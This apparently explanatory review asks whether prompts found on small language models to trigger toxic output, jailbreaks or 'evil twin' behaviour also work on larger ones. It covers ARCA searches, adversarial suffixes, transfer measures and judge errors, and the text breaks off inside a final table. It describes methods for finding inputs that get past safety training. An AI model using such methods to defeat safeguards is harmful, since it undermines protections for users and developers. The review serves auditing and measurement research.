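# Prompt transfer across model sizes: do inputs that trigger a behaviour in a small language model trigger it in a larger one?

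## What prompt transfer is and how it is measured

Prompt transfer occurs when a prompt that produces some behaviour in one language model produces the same behaviour in another. Researchers find the prompt on a source model, usually a small one, then try it unchanged on a target model, usually a larger one or one available only through a company's interface. The behaviour can be anything an observer can recognise, such as an insult, a switch from French to English, a wrong answer, or an answer to a request the model normally refuses. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, used the term for how reliably prompts that work on a smaller model also work on a larger one. They searched GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for prompts that lead to toxic comments, and gave a hundred of those prompts to its successor, GPT-3.

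How often transfer occurs depends heavily on what counts as the same behaviour. Of the hundred outputs GPT-3 gave in that experiment, 4% matched exactly, 50% matched on the first token and 21% were toxic.

### Models, tokens and outputs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the step. Under greedy decoding the program always picks the most probable token, so a prompt x has one fixed output. The i-th token of that output is

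oᵢ = the token v with the highest p(v | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

Chat services usually sample instead, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often improbable tokens are chosen. The same prompt can therefore produce different behaviour from one run to the next. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took requests that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at a high temperature. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those requests got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Whether a prompt works therefore depends on the decoding setting as well as the model.

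The size of a model is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Jones and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters. Developers often release a model family, which is a set of models of several sizes that share a design and much of their training. The cleanest example is Pythia, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They differ only in size and learned from the same data in the same order, which makes them useful for isolating the effects of size.

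Most chat models also go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A prompt that gets an answer anyway is a jailbreak. One common kind uses an adversarial suffix, a string, often meaningless to people, that a search procedure finds and the researcher adds to the end of the request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of transfer. A suffix made for one request may work on other requests to the same model (intra-model transfer), or it may work on a different model (inter-model transfer), which is the only kind relevant to differences in model size.

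### Why search on a small model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and compute whatever they like from them. With a restricted model, outsiders can at most send prompts and read the responses, perhaps with the log-probabilities the model assigns to a few tokens.

This difference determines where a search can run. Jones and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem: find a prompt x and an output o that score highly on some objective, where o is the model's greedy output for x. The objective might reward a harmless-looking prompt and a toxic output. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are over 100 trillion three-token prompts, and very few of them do what the researcher wants. Gradients estimate how the score would change if the input changed, so the search does not have to try every token in every position, but computing them requires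 the model's parameters. A search also runs the model many times, and each run of a large model takes a lot of compute.

Searching on a small model can save money when the target model is open, and may be the only way to use gradients when the target is restricted. Jones and colleagues gave both as reasons to care about transfer, and left the problem of auditing a model using only its API for later work.

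### Four ways to call two outputs the same

The strictest measure is exact match, which requires the source and target models to produce the same output, token for token. First-token match requires only that the two outputs begin with the same token.

One can also compare the probabilities behind the outputs. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, did this for two prompts on a single model. They let the model write texts after one prompt and computed how much less probable the same texts were after the other. The average drop in log-probability estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The same arithmetic can compare two models on one prompt:

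D = the average, over texts d that the source writes after x, of log p_source(d | x) − log p_target(d | x)

The loosest measure is behaviour match, in which a person, a classifier or another language model judges whether the target's output shows the behaviour, whatever its wording.

An invented case shows how far these can disagree. Let the prompt be "Tuesday lantern soup for", let the behaviour be that the model names an animal, and count each word as one token. The source and three possible targets give these probabilities to whole outputs:

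| Model | "the old grey cat" | "a sleepy tabby" | "the end of March" | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Target A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Target B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Target C | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The source's greedy output is "the old grey cat". The targets score as follows, with D in natural logarithms and "anything else" treated as a single text:

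| Target | Greedy output | Exact match | First-token match | Distance D | Behaviour match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "the old grey cat" | yes | yes | 1.26 | yes |
| B | "the end of March" | no | yes | 1.34 | no |
| C | "a sleepy tabby" | no | no | 0.04 | yes |

Exact match finds one success in three. First-token match and behaviour match both find two, but not the same two. The distance ranks C far ahead of the others, although C fails both token tests, and it barely separates A from B, although A names the cat and B names no animal at all. (A is much surer of the cat than the source is and gives the tabby almost no chance, and D counts that as a large difference.)

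### Where the measures go wrong

Exact match counts a paraphrase as a failure. That is acceptable for the two-token outputs that Jones and colleagues compared. In an answer of several paragraphs, one different word near the start can change the rest of the text, so hardly any answers will match exactly.

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, so a word that is one token for the source model may be two for the target. First-token match therefore requires the two models to have comparable tokenizers. Otherwise, one has to compare first words.

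The first-token match rate also rises when many outputs share a common opening. When Jones and colleagues searched for French-looking prompts that GPT-2 would complete in English, many of the outputs began "of the" or "in the". If two unrelated models each begin with "of" on 40% of such prompts, their first tokens will match on 16% of prompts from that word alone (0.4 × 0.4), and every other common opening adds to the total. A match rate of 50% therefore means little without an estimate of how much comes from common openings.

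The first token of a response also doesn't determine what follows. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.65 on school mathematics problems. When they forced it to start with the twentieth most likely token instead, it still solved 85.4% of the problems, against 87.7% with the most likely one. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that in multiple-choice tests, first-token scores heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write. An "A" at the start of a response may mean option A or just be the first word of a sentence.

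Refusals are a partial exception. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training in Llama and Gemma models mostly changes the first few tokens of the response, so the opening helps show whether the model refused. But a model can also refuse and then comply. The instructions for judges in *WildGuard* (2024), a set of moderation tools, have a category for such responses and count them as compliance.

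Many jailbreak searches aim at a fixed opening phrase of agreement, so their objective has the same problem. A model can produce the phrase without the behaviour. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guiding not Forcing* that a model may also go straight into the harmful answer without the phrase. They also found that models format the same list of steps differently, one with bold type and another with an extra blank line. A search that requires the source model's phrasing and formatting looks for prompts that suit that model in particular.

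The distance D avoids the problem of openings, but computing it requires log-probabilities for whole texts that another model wrote, and these are often unavailable for a restricted model. D also does not distinguish changes of layout from changes of substance.

Behaviour match is the measure closest to what most people want to know, but it is only as reliable as the person or program that judges the responses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models with three different judges. One method, which relies on translation, succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the judge only checked that no stock refusal phrase appeared, but on 2.7% when a language model checked whether the response was specific and convincing. They then examined 50 of the responses from Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that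 31 just translated the request back into English.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic of such errors. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

reported rate = (share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α)

If two models have the same true rate of 0.5, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still produce different reported rates. If it correctly labels 76% of the first model's successes but mislabels 16% of its failures as successes, the reported rate is 0.46. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second model, the reported rate is 0.60. Transfer studies are especially prone to this error because they compare outputs from different models, and large and small models write differently.

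Judges can also agree closely with human raters. Ball and colleagues found 98.65% agreement for theirs, but only on the models and hundred requests they tested, so researchers studying a new pair of models need to check their judge again.

### The transfer rate

With a measure chosen, the transfer rate is

transfer rate = (number of prompts that work on both source and target) ÷ (number of prompts that work on the source)

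A transfer rate depends on which prompts are in its denominator. A prompt that never worked on the source model has no effect to transfer. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) defines transferability over only the prompts that worked on the source, but many published figures use a different denominator. The transfer table in *JevOut* (2026), for instance, includes cases that failed on the source.

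The transfer rate can depend heavily on whether it includes prompts that failed on the original model. Melamed and colleagues optimised 100 prompts on Vicuna-7B and tested them on a range of models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Vicuna-7B itself earned the top mark on 71 prompts, and the larger Vicuna-13B on 64. The transfer rate is 64% if all 100 prompts count. If only the 71 that succeeded on Vicuna-7B count, the rate is somewhere between 49% and 90%, because the two models could have as few as 35 successful prompts in common or as many as 64.

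Yang and colleagues report source and target success separately. Prompts that a standard search found on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 31.5% of test requests on that model and 46.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. At least 15 percentage points of the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure must come from requests on which the prompt had failed on Llama-3-8B, so those successes were not transferred from the source.

When outputs are sampled, measured transfer also depends on the number of tries. If a prompt works with probability p on each try, the chance that it works at least once in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a prompt with p = 1% has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Giving the target many tries and the source only one will therefore produce a high measured rate of transfer. A prompt that worked once on the source may also have worked by luck. *The Great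 Pretender* (2026) shows that success rates can drop sharply when a prompt must succeed more than once. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but it tests a setting that users may never encounter.

### Two controls

A transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the target model shows the behaviour on ordinary prompts. A rate of 30% would be striking if the target almost never did so, but would be no evidence of transfer if it did so 30% of the time.

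Every transfer rate needs a base rate, which is how often the target model shows the behaviour on comparable prompts that no search produced. For jailbreaks, these are the plain requests without a suffix. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 of them on Vicuna and got a base rate of 30%, 4% or 24%, depending on the judge, while Llama 2's was zero under all three. The base rate should be measured with the same number of tries as the transfer test. In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, Llama 2 answered 83% of 160 plain requests at least once in 50 tries at high temperature. An earlier study that tried each of the same requests once had reported 31%. Some of the requests, such as one for tips on dating apps, were hardly harmful. In their transfer charts, Ball and colleagues leave out every request that succeeds without a suffix, so that these successes don't count as transfer.

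The other control is the direct rate, which is how often a search run on the target itself finds prompts that work there. Without it, a low transfer rate could mean either that the prompts are specific to the source or that the target resists all prompts. In tests by Yang and colleagues, prompts from a standard search on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 2.2% of requests to Llama-2-7B, while the same search run directly on Llama-2-7B reached 50.8%. Llama-2-7B was therefore vulnerable to the search, and the transfer rate was low because the prompts were largely specific to Llama-3-8B.

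Outsiders cannot use gradients to measure the direct rate on a restricted target. They can search only by sending prompts and reading the answers, and if they find few prompts that work, the search may simply have been weak. The same problem arises whenever someone tries to infer the safety of a closed system from tests on an open one.

### When "larger" is an assumption

Developers rarely publish the parameter counts of their commercial models. Among the targets that Melamed and colleagues tried, open models such as Llama2-13b-chat have their size in the name, while names like Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and mistral-medium show only where a commercial model ranks within its company's range. A flagship commercial model is probably larger than an open model with 7 billion parameters, but it could be three times larger or three hundred. It may even be unclear which of two commercial models is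 larger.

Knowing both models' sizes is also not enough to isolate the effect of size. *AdversaBench* (2026) took 15 prompts that had broken Llama 3.1 8B and tried them on Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times the size. The two models also come from different releases, so a prompt may have failed on the larger one because of its size or because of its later training. Only a family like Pythia, where size alone varies, can separate these explanations, and no commercial target belongs to such a family.

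## From GPT-2 to GPT-3: toxic completions

Jones and colleagues wanted to find rare failures in language models before anyone relied on those models. They used an automatic search because people who write test prompts by hand often don't think of the ones that cause such failures. The paper describes the GPT-3 test in only a few paragraphs, and the test's results depend on how the search chose the prompts.

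### Auditing as a search

The search needs a precise description of the behaviour it is looking for. Jones and colleagues provide one with an auditing objective φ(x, o), a function that gives a score to every pair of prompt x and output o. The problem is then to

maximise φ(x, o) over all x and o, subject to f(x) = o

where f(x) is the model's greedy output for x. Without the constraint, the search could pair any prompt with any insult, whether or not the model would ever write it.

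When the goal is to find prompts that lead to one particular output, φ is 1 for that output and 0 for all others. For language switching, φ adds a score for how French the prompt is to a score for how English the output is. For insults about celebrities, φ is higher when the prompt begins with the celebrity's name and contains nothing toxic, but the output is toxic.

When the researchers used a neural toxicity classifier in the objective φ, the search found non-toxic text that the classifier rated as toxic. So they switched to a cruder score that rates each token separately and adds up the ratings.

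One could also use φ as a filter that blocks bad outputs as the model writes them. Jones and colleagues point out that such a filter also blocks harmless outputs that φ scores wrongly, and that a model instructing a moving robot may have to give some instruction. False alarms do much less harm in an audit, where someone can review and discard them.

### How ARCA searches

The constraint f(x) = o makes it hard to use gradients. Under greedy decoding, a small change to the input either leaves the output as it was or switches it abruptly. Jones and colleagues replace the constraint with a second term in the objective:

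maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Raising p(o | x), the probability of the output given the prompt, tends to make o the greedy output. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, o is certain to be the greedy output. This is because the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each token's probability must also be above 0.5, and no other token can be more likely at that position. In practice, o was often the greedy output at much lower probabilities.

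Their algorithm, Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), starts with random tokens and improves one position at a time while the others stay fixed. Trying every token in a position would take one run of the model for each candidate. Earlier methods used a single gradient to estimate all the candidates' scores at once, which works poorly for tokens in the output. The gradient of log p(o | x) reflects how a token changes the probability of the tokens after it, but not how probable the token is given the ones before it, so it is zero for the last token of the output.

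ARCA avoids this by splitting the score of a candidate token v at output position i into two parts:

exact part = λ log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x)

estimated part = φ(x, o with v in position i) + λ log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v)

One run of the model gives the exact part of the score for every token v, because a language model produces probabilities for its whole vocabulary. ARCA uses gradients only for the estimated part, and averages them over several random tokens to make the estimate more reliable. It then computes the full score for the most promising candidates and keeps the best one.

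The exact part matters most when the search must find the prompt and the output together. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues searched for harmless prompts that GPT-2 would complete with something toxic, without fixing the prompt or the completion in advance. ARCA reliably found examples, while AutoPrompt, an earlier method that relies on the gradient alone, found none.

### The transfer test

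The prompts for the transfer test came from an easier experiment, in which the researchers chose the toxic output beforehand. They took short comments from CivilComments, a public dataset of comments on online articles with human toxicity ratings, and kept those that at least half of the raters considered toxic. This left 332 two-token comments. ARCA then searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 write each comment under greedy decoding. Prompts could not share tokens with the comment, which stopped GPT-2 from simply copying, but they did not have to be harmless.

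Jones and colleagues gave a model they call GPT-3 davinci-002 100 random three-token prompts that had worked on GPT-2. They compared its outputs with GPT-2's and checked them by hand for toxicity. The share of GPT-3 outputs that were toxic is therefore a transfer rate in the strict sense.

With only 100 prompts, these shares could easily have come out differently. For an observed share s of n prompts, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

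(s + z²/2n ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

| Result on GPT-3 | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First token the same as GPT-2's | 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| Whole output the same | 4 of 100 | 2% to 10% |
| Output toxic | 21 of 100 | 14% to 30% |
| Second token the same, given that the first was | 4 of 50 | 3% to 19% |

The paper's main text rounds the 21% to twenty percent. The intervals account only for random variation in which prompts were sampled, not for mistakes in judging toxicity or the possibility that other kinds of prompts could give different results.

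The last row depends on the first two, since the whole output can match only if the first token does, but it is still surprisingly low. In the 50 cases where GPT-3 wrote the same first token as GPT-2, both models were then continuing the same text, yet they agreed on the next token in only 4. If the second token had matched as often as the first, there would have been about 25 exact matches. This may be because many of the shared first tokens were common words that fit almost anything, but Jones and colleagues do not list the 100 pairs of outputs, so this is hard to check.

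A matching first token is also limited evidence that an output is toxic. Only 21 outputs were toxic, so at least 29 of the 50 outputs whose first token matched GPT-2's were not.

Exact match, by contrast, undercounts transfer. Of GPT-3's 21 toxic outputs, four were identical to GPT-2's and the other 17 used different words. Jones and colleagues give two examples of rewording from their celebrity experiment, both about well-known politicians. In one, GPT-3 made the same accusation as GPT-2 without using any of the same words. In the other, it began with the same word but produced a longer insult. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that a behaviour can survive a change of wording but are weak evidence of how often it does.

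### Is 50% a high rate of agreement?

Two language models trained on similar text often choose the same next word, whether or not the prompt was found by a search. Speculative decoding depends on this. A small model drafts several tokens, and a large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. In the greedy version, as *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) explains, the large model accepts a drafted token only if it has accepted all the earlier ones and the token is its own first choice. The acceptance rate for the first drafted token is therefore a first-token match rate, measured on ordinary text.

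There is a more forgiving version in which both models sample. The probability of acceptance is then

1 − TV(p, q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two models give to each token. Suppose that a small model gives "the" 0.41 and "a" 0.40, while a large one gives "the" 0.40 and "a" 0.41, and they agree on everything else. The total variation distance is 0.01, so the large model accepts 99% of the small one's tokens. Under greedy decoding, it rejects the small model's choice every time. A mismatch in the GPT-3 test could therefore come from a tiny difference between the models or from a large one.

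The greedy version gives a rough idea of how much agreement to expect. Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a once it has accepted the ones before it. A draft of four tokens then contributes a + a² + a³ + a⁴ tokens per check on average, which is 0.94 when a is 0.5 and 2.36 when a is 0.8. Unless the small model takes almost no compute to run, the method is worthwhile only for pairs that agree more than half the time. An agreement rate of 50% may therefore well be lower than two related models would reach on ordinary sentences.

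A lower figure would not be surprising. ARCA picks prompts that GPT-2 completes with one specific toxic comment, and some of those completions will be quirks of GPT-2. Three tokens of near-gibberish also give the models much less context than a paragraph of normal text.

Agreement on ordinary text is thus closer to a ceiling than to a base rate. Shuffling the pairs would give a better base rate, by comparing each GPT-3 output with what GPT-2 wrote for a different prompt. If the first tokens still matched 40% of the time, the 50% would mostly reflect common openings, but if they matched only 3% of the time, the agreement would clearly depend on the prompts. The shuffle needs no new queries to either model, but Jones and colleagues report neither this figure nor how often GPT-2 and GPT-3 agree on ordinary text.

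### Toxic prompts and ordinary phrases

The 21% toxicity rate needs its own base rate for comparison, and that base rate could be substantial. Jones and colleagues print ten randomly chosen three-token prompts that lead GPT-2 to produce two-token toxic comments. Five contain a swear word or a slur, and three more contain a word such as "liar" or "bigot". Language models tend to continue a text in the style of its opening, so GPT-3 might write something toxic after many strings like these even if no search had selected them.

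To test whether the search itself mattered, one could randomly mix the tokens of the 100 prompts into 100 new ones and give those to GPT-3. The new prompts would contain just as many rude words, but they would no longer each trigger a particular toxic completion in GPT-2. If about 20 of them still led to toxic outputs from GPT-3, the search would have contributed nothing that carried over. Testing prompts from the experiment that required harmless wording would be even more informative, because a toxic completion of a harmless prompt is harder to attribute to the prompt's style.

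Some of the prompts ARCA found transfer because they are the beginnings of common English phrases. GPT-2 completes "winners and" with "losers", and "imposed the" with "death penalty", and almost any model that has learned English will do the same. This counts as prompt transfer under the usual definition and would raise the match rate, but it doesn't reveal a flaw that the two models share.

The successful prompts may be skewed towards cases like these. ARCA could not find a prompt for every comment, and it presumably succeeded with the comments that GPT-2 is most likely to generate. GPT-3 may be likely to generate those too, in which case the transfer rate would be lower than 21% for rarer failures, which interested Jones and colleagues most.

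They also ran ARCA directly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and found prompts there too. These prompts were more natural than those from GPT-2 at every length, as measured by their log-perplexity under GPT-3 (the average negative log-probability per token). The average gap was 1.8, so if the logarithms are natural, GPT-3 assigned tokens in the GPT-J prompts about six times the probability on average. Prompts that are more probable under the target model might transfer better, but the paper reports transfer rates only for GPT-2's prompts on GPT-3. Testing GPT-2's prompts on GPT-J would have been useful, because the researchers could have compared them with the prompts they found by searching GPT-J directly.

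### Which model was davinci-002?

The name "GPT-3 davinci-002" is ambiguous, and which model it refers to affects what the test compared. Jones and colleagues published their paper in March 2023, but OpenAI did not announce the model called simply davinci-002 until after July 2023, in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. Two other models, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, had names with the same ending. OpenAI's fault notice *Degraded performance on text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002* (2023) shows that the company was running both in February 2023.

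The second was mainly for completing code, so text-davinci-002 is the more likely target for a test about toxic comments. The paper's description of its target as the current version of GPT-3 is consistent with this but does not confirm it.

If the target was text-davinci-002, it had been through instruction tuning. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate human-written demonstrations and outputs from earlier models that human raters had given the top mark of 7 out of 7. The post corrects a widespread belief that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model writes answers and training adjusts it according to how well they score.

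The experiment therefore changed at least three things at once: the model's size, its training data and whether it had been trained to follow instructions. The difference in size is uncertain. The original GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 230 times as many as the GPT-2 in the test, but OpenAI later classed text-davinci-002 as GPT-3.5, so that model may have had a different number.

Instruction tuning probably made toxic outputs rarer, since raters are unlikely to give insults top marks. A base model of the same size, trained only to predict text, might have produced more than 21 toxic outputs. The effect of instruction tuning on token matches is harder to guess. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, text-davinci-002 was more confident in its outputs than the base model davinci, and its outputs varied less. A model that begins most of its outputs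 in the same few ways will match GPT-2 often only if GPT-2 tends to begin its outputs in those ways too.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the test on the same model. The forum post *OpenAI Deprecation Summary* lists text-davinci-002 among the models that OpenAI planned to retire by 4 January 2024. Later, entering the paper's label into the API would have reached the newer model, which OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models. A different result from that model would not disprove the original result.

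### ToxSearch and graded toxicity

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) tested whether toxic outputs carry over between newer models that have had safety training. The researchers searched for prompts on a source model, Llama 3.1 8B, using an evolutionary method, which needs no gradients. The method varies existing prompts, keeps the ones that work best and repeats. The search started from 100 harmful questions and ran for 50 generations, and the researchers ran it ten times. They scored the answers with Google's Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1.

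The highest-scoring prompts from all ten runs came to 437 after duplicates were removed. Each prompt was then tried once on six other models with the same decoding settings.

| Model | Mean toxicity | Fall from source | Refused or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 30% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 39% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 44% | 25.6% |
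| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 45% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 54% | 43.9% |

(One passage of the paper labels both Llama 3.2 models "1B". The table follows a later passage, in which Shelar and Desell give the lowest score to the 3B model.)

Mean toxicity was lower on every target model than on the source model, but the highest single score on each target, between 0.399 and 0.543, was still above the source's mean.

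Part of the fall would probably have appeared even on the same model. Llama 3.1 8B sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7. The search scored a prompt once each time it turned up, and the researchers kept its highest score. Some prompts must have made the list because of a lucky sample, and these would tend to score lower when tested again. Shelar and Desell do not report retesting the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, which would have shown how much of the fall comes from this selection. The GPT-2 test does not have this problem, because ARCA chose its prompts under greedy decoding.

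In Shelar and Desell's results, Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest score of all the targets, and Qwen and Mistral, which come from other developers, had the highest. This contradicts the statement in their conclusion that transfer was strongest within the Llama family.

The refusals may explain why. If the averages include refusals, and a typical refusal scores 0.05, then the answers that were not refusals averaged

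(0.158 − 0.439 × 0.05) ÷ 0.561 = 0.24

on Llama 3.2 3B. The same sum for Llama 3.2 1B also gives 0.24, which is exactly Qwen's average. The 0.05 is a guess, but it shows that the two Llama models might differ from Qwen only in how often they refuse. When they do answer, the prompts could be working just as well.

A fall in average score is also difficult to convert into a transfer rate. Shelar and Desell set no threshold for a toxic answer, and scores on the source model, Llama 3.1 8B, were modest, ranging from 0.28 to 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, few of the 437 prompts would count as having worked on it. Shelar and Desell also do not report how the original 100 questions scored on the six targets, so Qwen's 0.240 might be a sign of transfer or might be the usual score for its answers to harmful questions.

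The range of sizes is also narrow. Gemma 2 9B is the only target larger than the source, by about a billion parameters. Its average score was the same as that of Phi-3.5 Mini, one of the smaller models tested.

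## Small to large and large to small: does direction matter?

Jones and colleagues moved toxic prompts from a small model to a large one, while Shelar and Desell moved theirs mostly to smaller models. Comparing their results cannot show whether direction matters, because the two studies used different models, searches and measures. Melamed and colleagues tested both directions with one method and one model family.

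### Evil twins

Melamed and colleagues looked for strings that people can't read but that make a model behave as it does on an ordinary prompt. They call such a string the prompt's evil twin. To find one, they let the model write 100 texts in response to the ordinary prompt p\*, then search for another prompt p that makes the same texts as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the distance between the two prompts, which is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average drop in the log-probability of the texts when p replaces p\*. Suppose that a model answers three prompts with these probabilities:

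| Prompt | "Red" | "Blue" | "Yellow" | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Name a primary colour." | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| an unreadable string | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "What's your favourite colour?" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The distance from the first prompt to the unreadable string is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.03

The same sum for the question about favourite colours gives 0.87. The string is the closer match for the model, although a person would say the two questions resemble each other.

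Real prompts gave similar results. Melamed and colleagues gave GPT-4 the texts that Vicuna-7B had written about how stars form, and GPT-4 produced a sensible question about the creation of new stars. That question had a distance of 16.3 from the original prompt, compared with only 4.4 for a jumble of word fragments from the search. These distances are much larger than in the invented example because the differences add up over all the tokens of a text.

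### Both directions in the Pythia family

To test the effect of model size, Melamed and colleagues took 100 sentences from HellaSwag, a dataset for testing common sense. They searched for a twin of each sentence on each of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured every twin's distance on the other six. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model.

Twins from the smallest model had an average distance of 13.29 on that model and 28.45 on the 6.9-billion model, 2.1 times as much. For twins from the 6.9-billion model, the distance fell slightly, from 19.72 on that model to 17.96 on the smallest. If the texts were 50 tokens long and the logarithms natural, a distance of 13.29 would make each token about 1.3 times less probable on average, and a distance of 28.45 would make it about 1.8 times less probable. Melamed and colleagues concluded that prompts transfer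 very well from larger models to smaller ones, but worse from smaller to larger.

That conclusion compares each twin's distance on the target with its distance on the source. But the search came much closer to the original prompts on the smallest model (13.29) than on the 6.9-billion one (19.72), so twins from the small model had more to lose. A fairer comparison is with the twins that the search found on the target itself, which play the role of the direct rate. The paper's full results contain the numbers for this:

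| Source → target | Distance on source | Distance on target | Target's own twins | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M → 6.9B | 13.29 | 28.45 | 19.72 | 8.73 |
| 6.9B → 70M | 19.72 | 17.96 | 13.29 | 4.67 |
| 1B → 6.9B | 18.06 | 21.57 | 19.72 | 1.85 |
| 6.9B → 1B | 19.72 | 22.71 | 18.06 | 4.65 |

Between the smallest and largest models, the asymmetry is much smaller. Twins from the small model are 44% further away than the large model's own twins, and twins from the large model are 35% further away than the small model's own. Between the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the asymmetry reverses, and the distance increases less when twins move from the smaller model to the larger one than when they move the other way.

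The seven models form 21 pairs. In all 11 pairs that include one of the two smallest models (70 and 160 million parameters), the extra distance is greater when prompts move from the smaller model to the larger. In all six pairs among models of 1 billion parameters or more, it is greater when they move from the larger to the smaller. The results suggest that very small models are poor sources of prompts, but not that prompts generally transfer badly from small models to large ones.

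The extra distance isn't a perfect measure either. If the search worked poorly on the larger models, their own twins are a weak baseline, and a better search would make prompts from other models look worse by comparison. A difference of one unit may also mean something different on a model that assigns higher probability to its answers.

### Unreadable prompts on commercial models

The 100 prompts that Melamed and colleagues moved from Vicuna-7B to other models were also evil twins. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3 for how faithfully it answered the original, readable prompt. On Vicuna-7B itself, the evil twins earned the top rating 71 times.

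| Target | Top rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| mistral-small | 67 | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 64 | 7 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
| mistral-medium | 54 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| mistral-tiny | 53 | 24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

Size has no consistent effect. The two Llama 2 models have identical top scores, and the two OpenAI models have nearly identical ones. Claude 3 Sonnet did better than the smaller Haiku, but mistral-medium did worse than mistral-small. With 100 prompts, each share could easily be off by nine or ten points.

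The models differ more in how often they received the lowest rating. Llama 2 rarely missed the point completely, perhaps because Vicuna is itself a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. GPT-4 had almost as many top ratings as Llama 2 but four times as many complete failures. In some of these, a model may have asked what the user meant by a garbled message, but the paper does not count these separately.

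These twins were also easier to understand than the Pythia ones. The Pythia searches started from arbitrary tokens, but each Vicuna search started from a readable prompt that GPT-4 had suggested, and many of the original words remained. One finished twin is still a plain English question about the meaning of a quotation. Others keep words such as "customer" or "eco" among the fragments, and a capable model could work out the topic from those alone. Gemini Pro's 75 top ratings, four more than the source model's, may partly reflect its skill at reading garbled text.

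On the source model, the strange-looking tokens in the twins affect the output too, not just the surviving words. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder, the output usually changed more for the twins than for the ordinary prompts. They didn't repeat this test on the commercial models. Giving those models only the readable words from each twin would show whether the rest of the string contributes to transfer.

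### Prompts that improve accuracy

Researchers also search for prompts that make a model better at ordinary tasks, and small-to-large transfer is thought to work better for these prompts. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that help GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then tried the five best prompts on four larger models. As a baseline, they measured each model's accuracy with only the fixed template that surrounds the review.

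| Model | Template only | With the prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (source) | 80.84% | 88.05% | 7.21 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.3B | 73.85% | 79.72% | 5.87 |
| OPT, 2.7B | 72.48% | 77.18% | 4.70 |
| T5-LM-XL, 3B | 52.75% | 63.30% | 10.55 |
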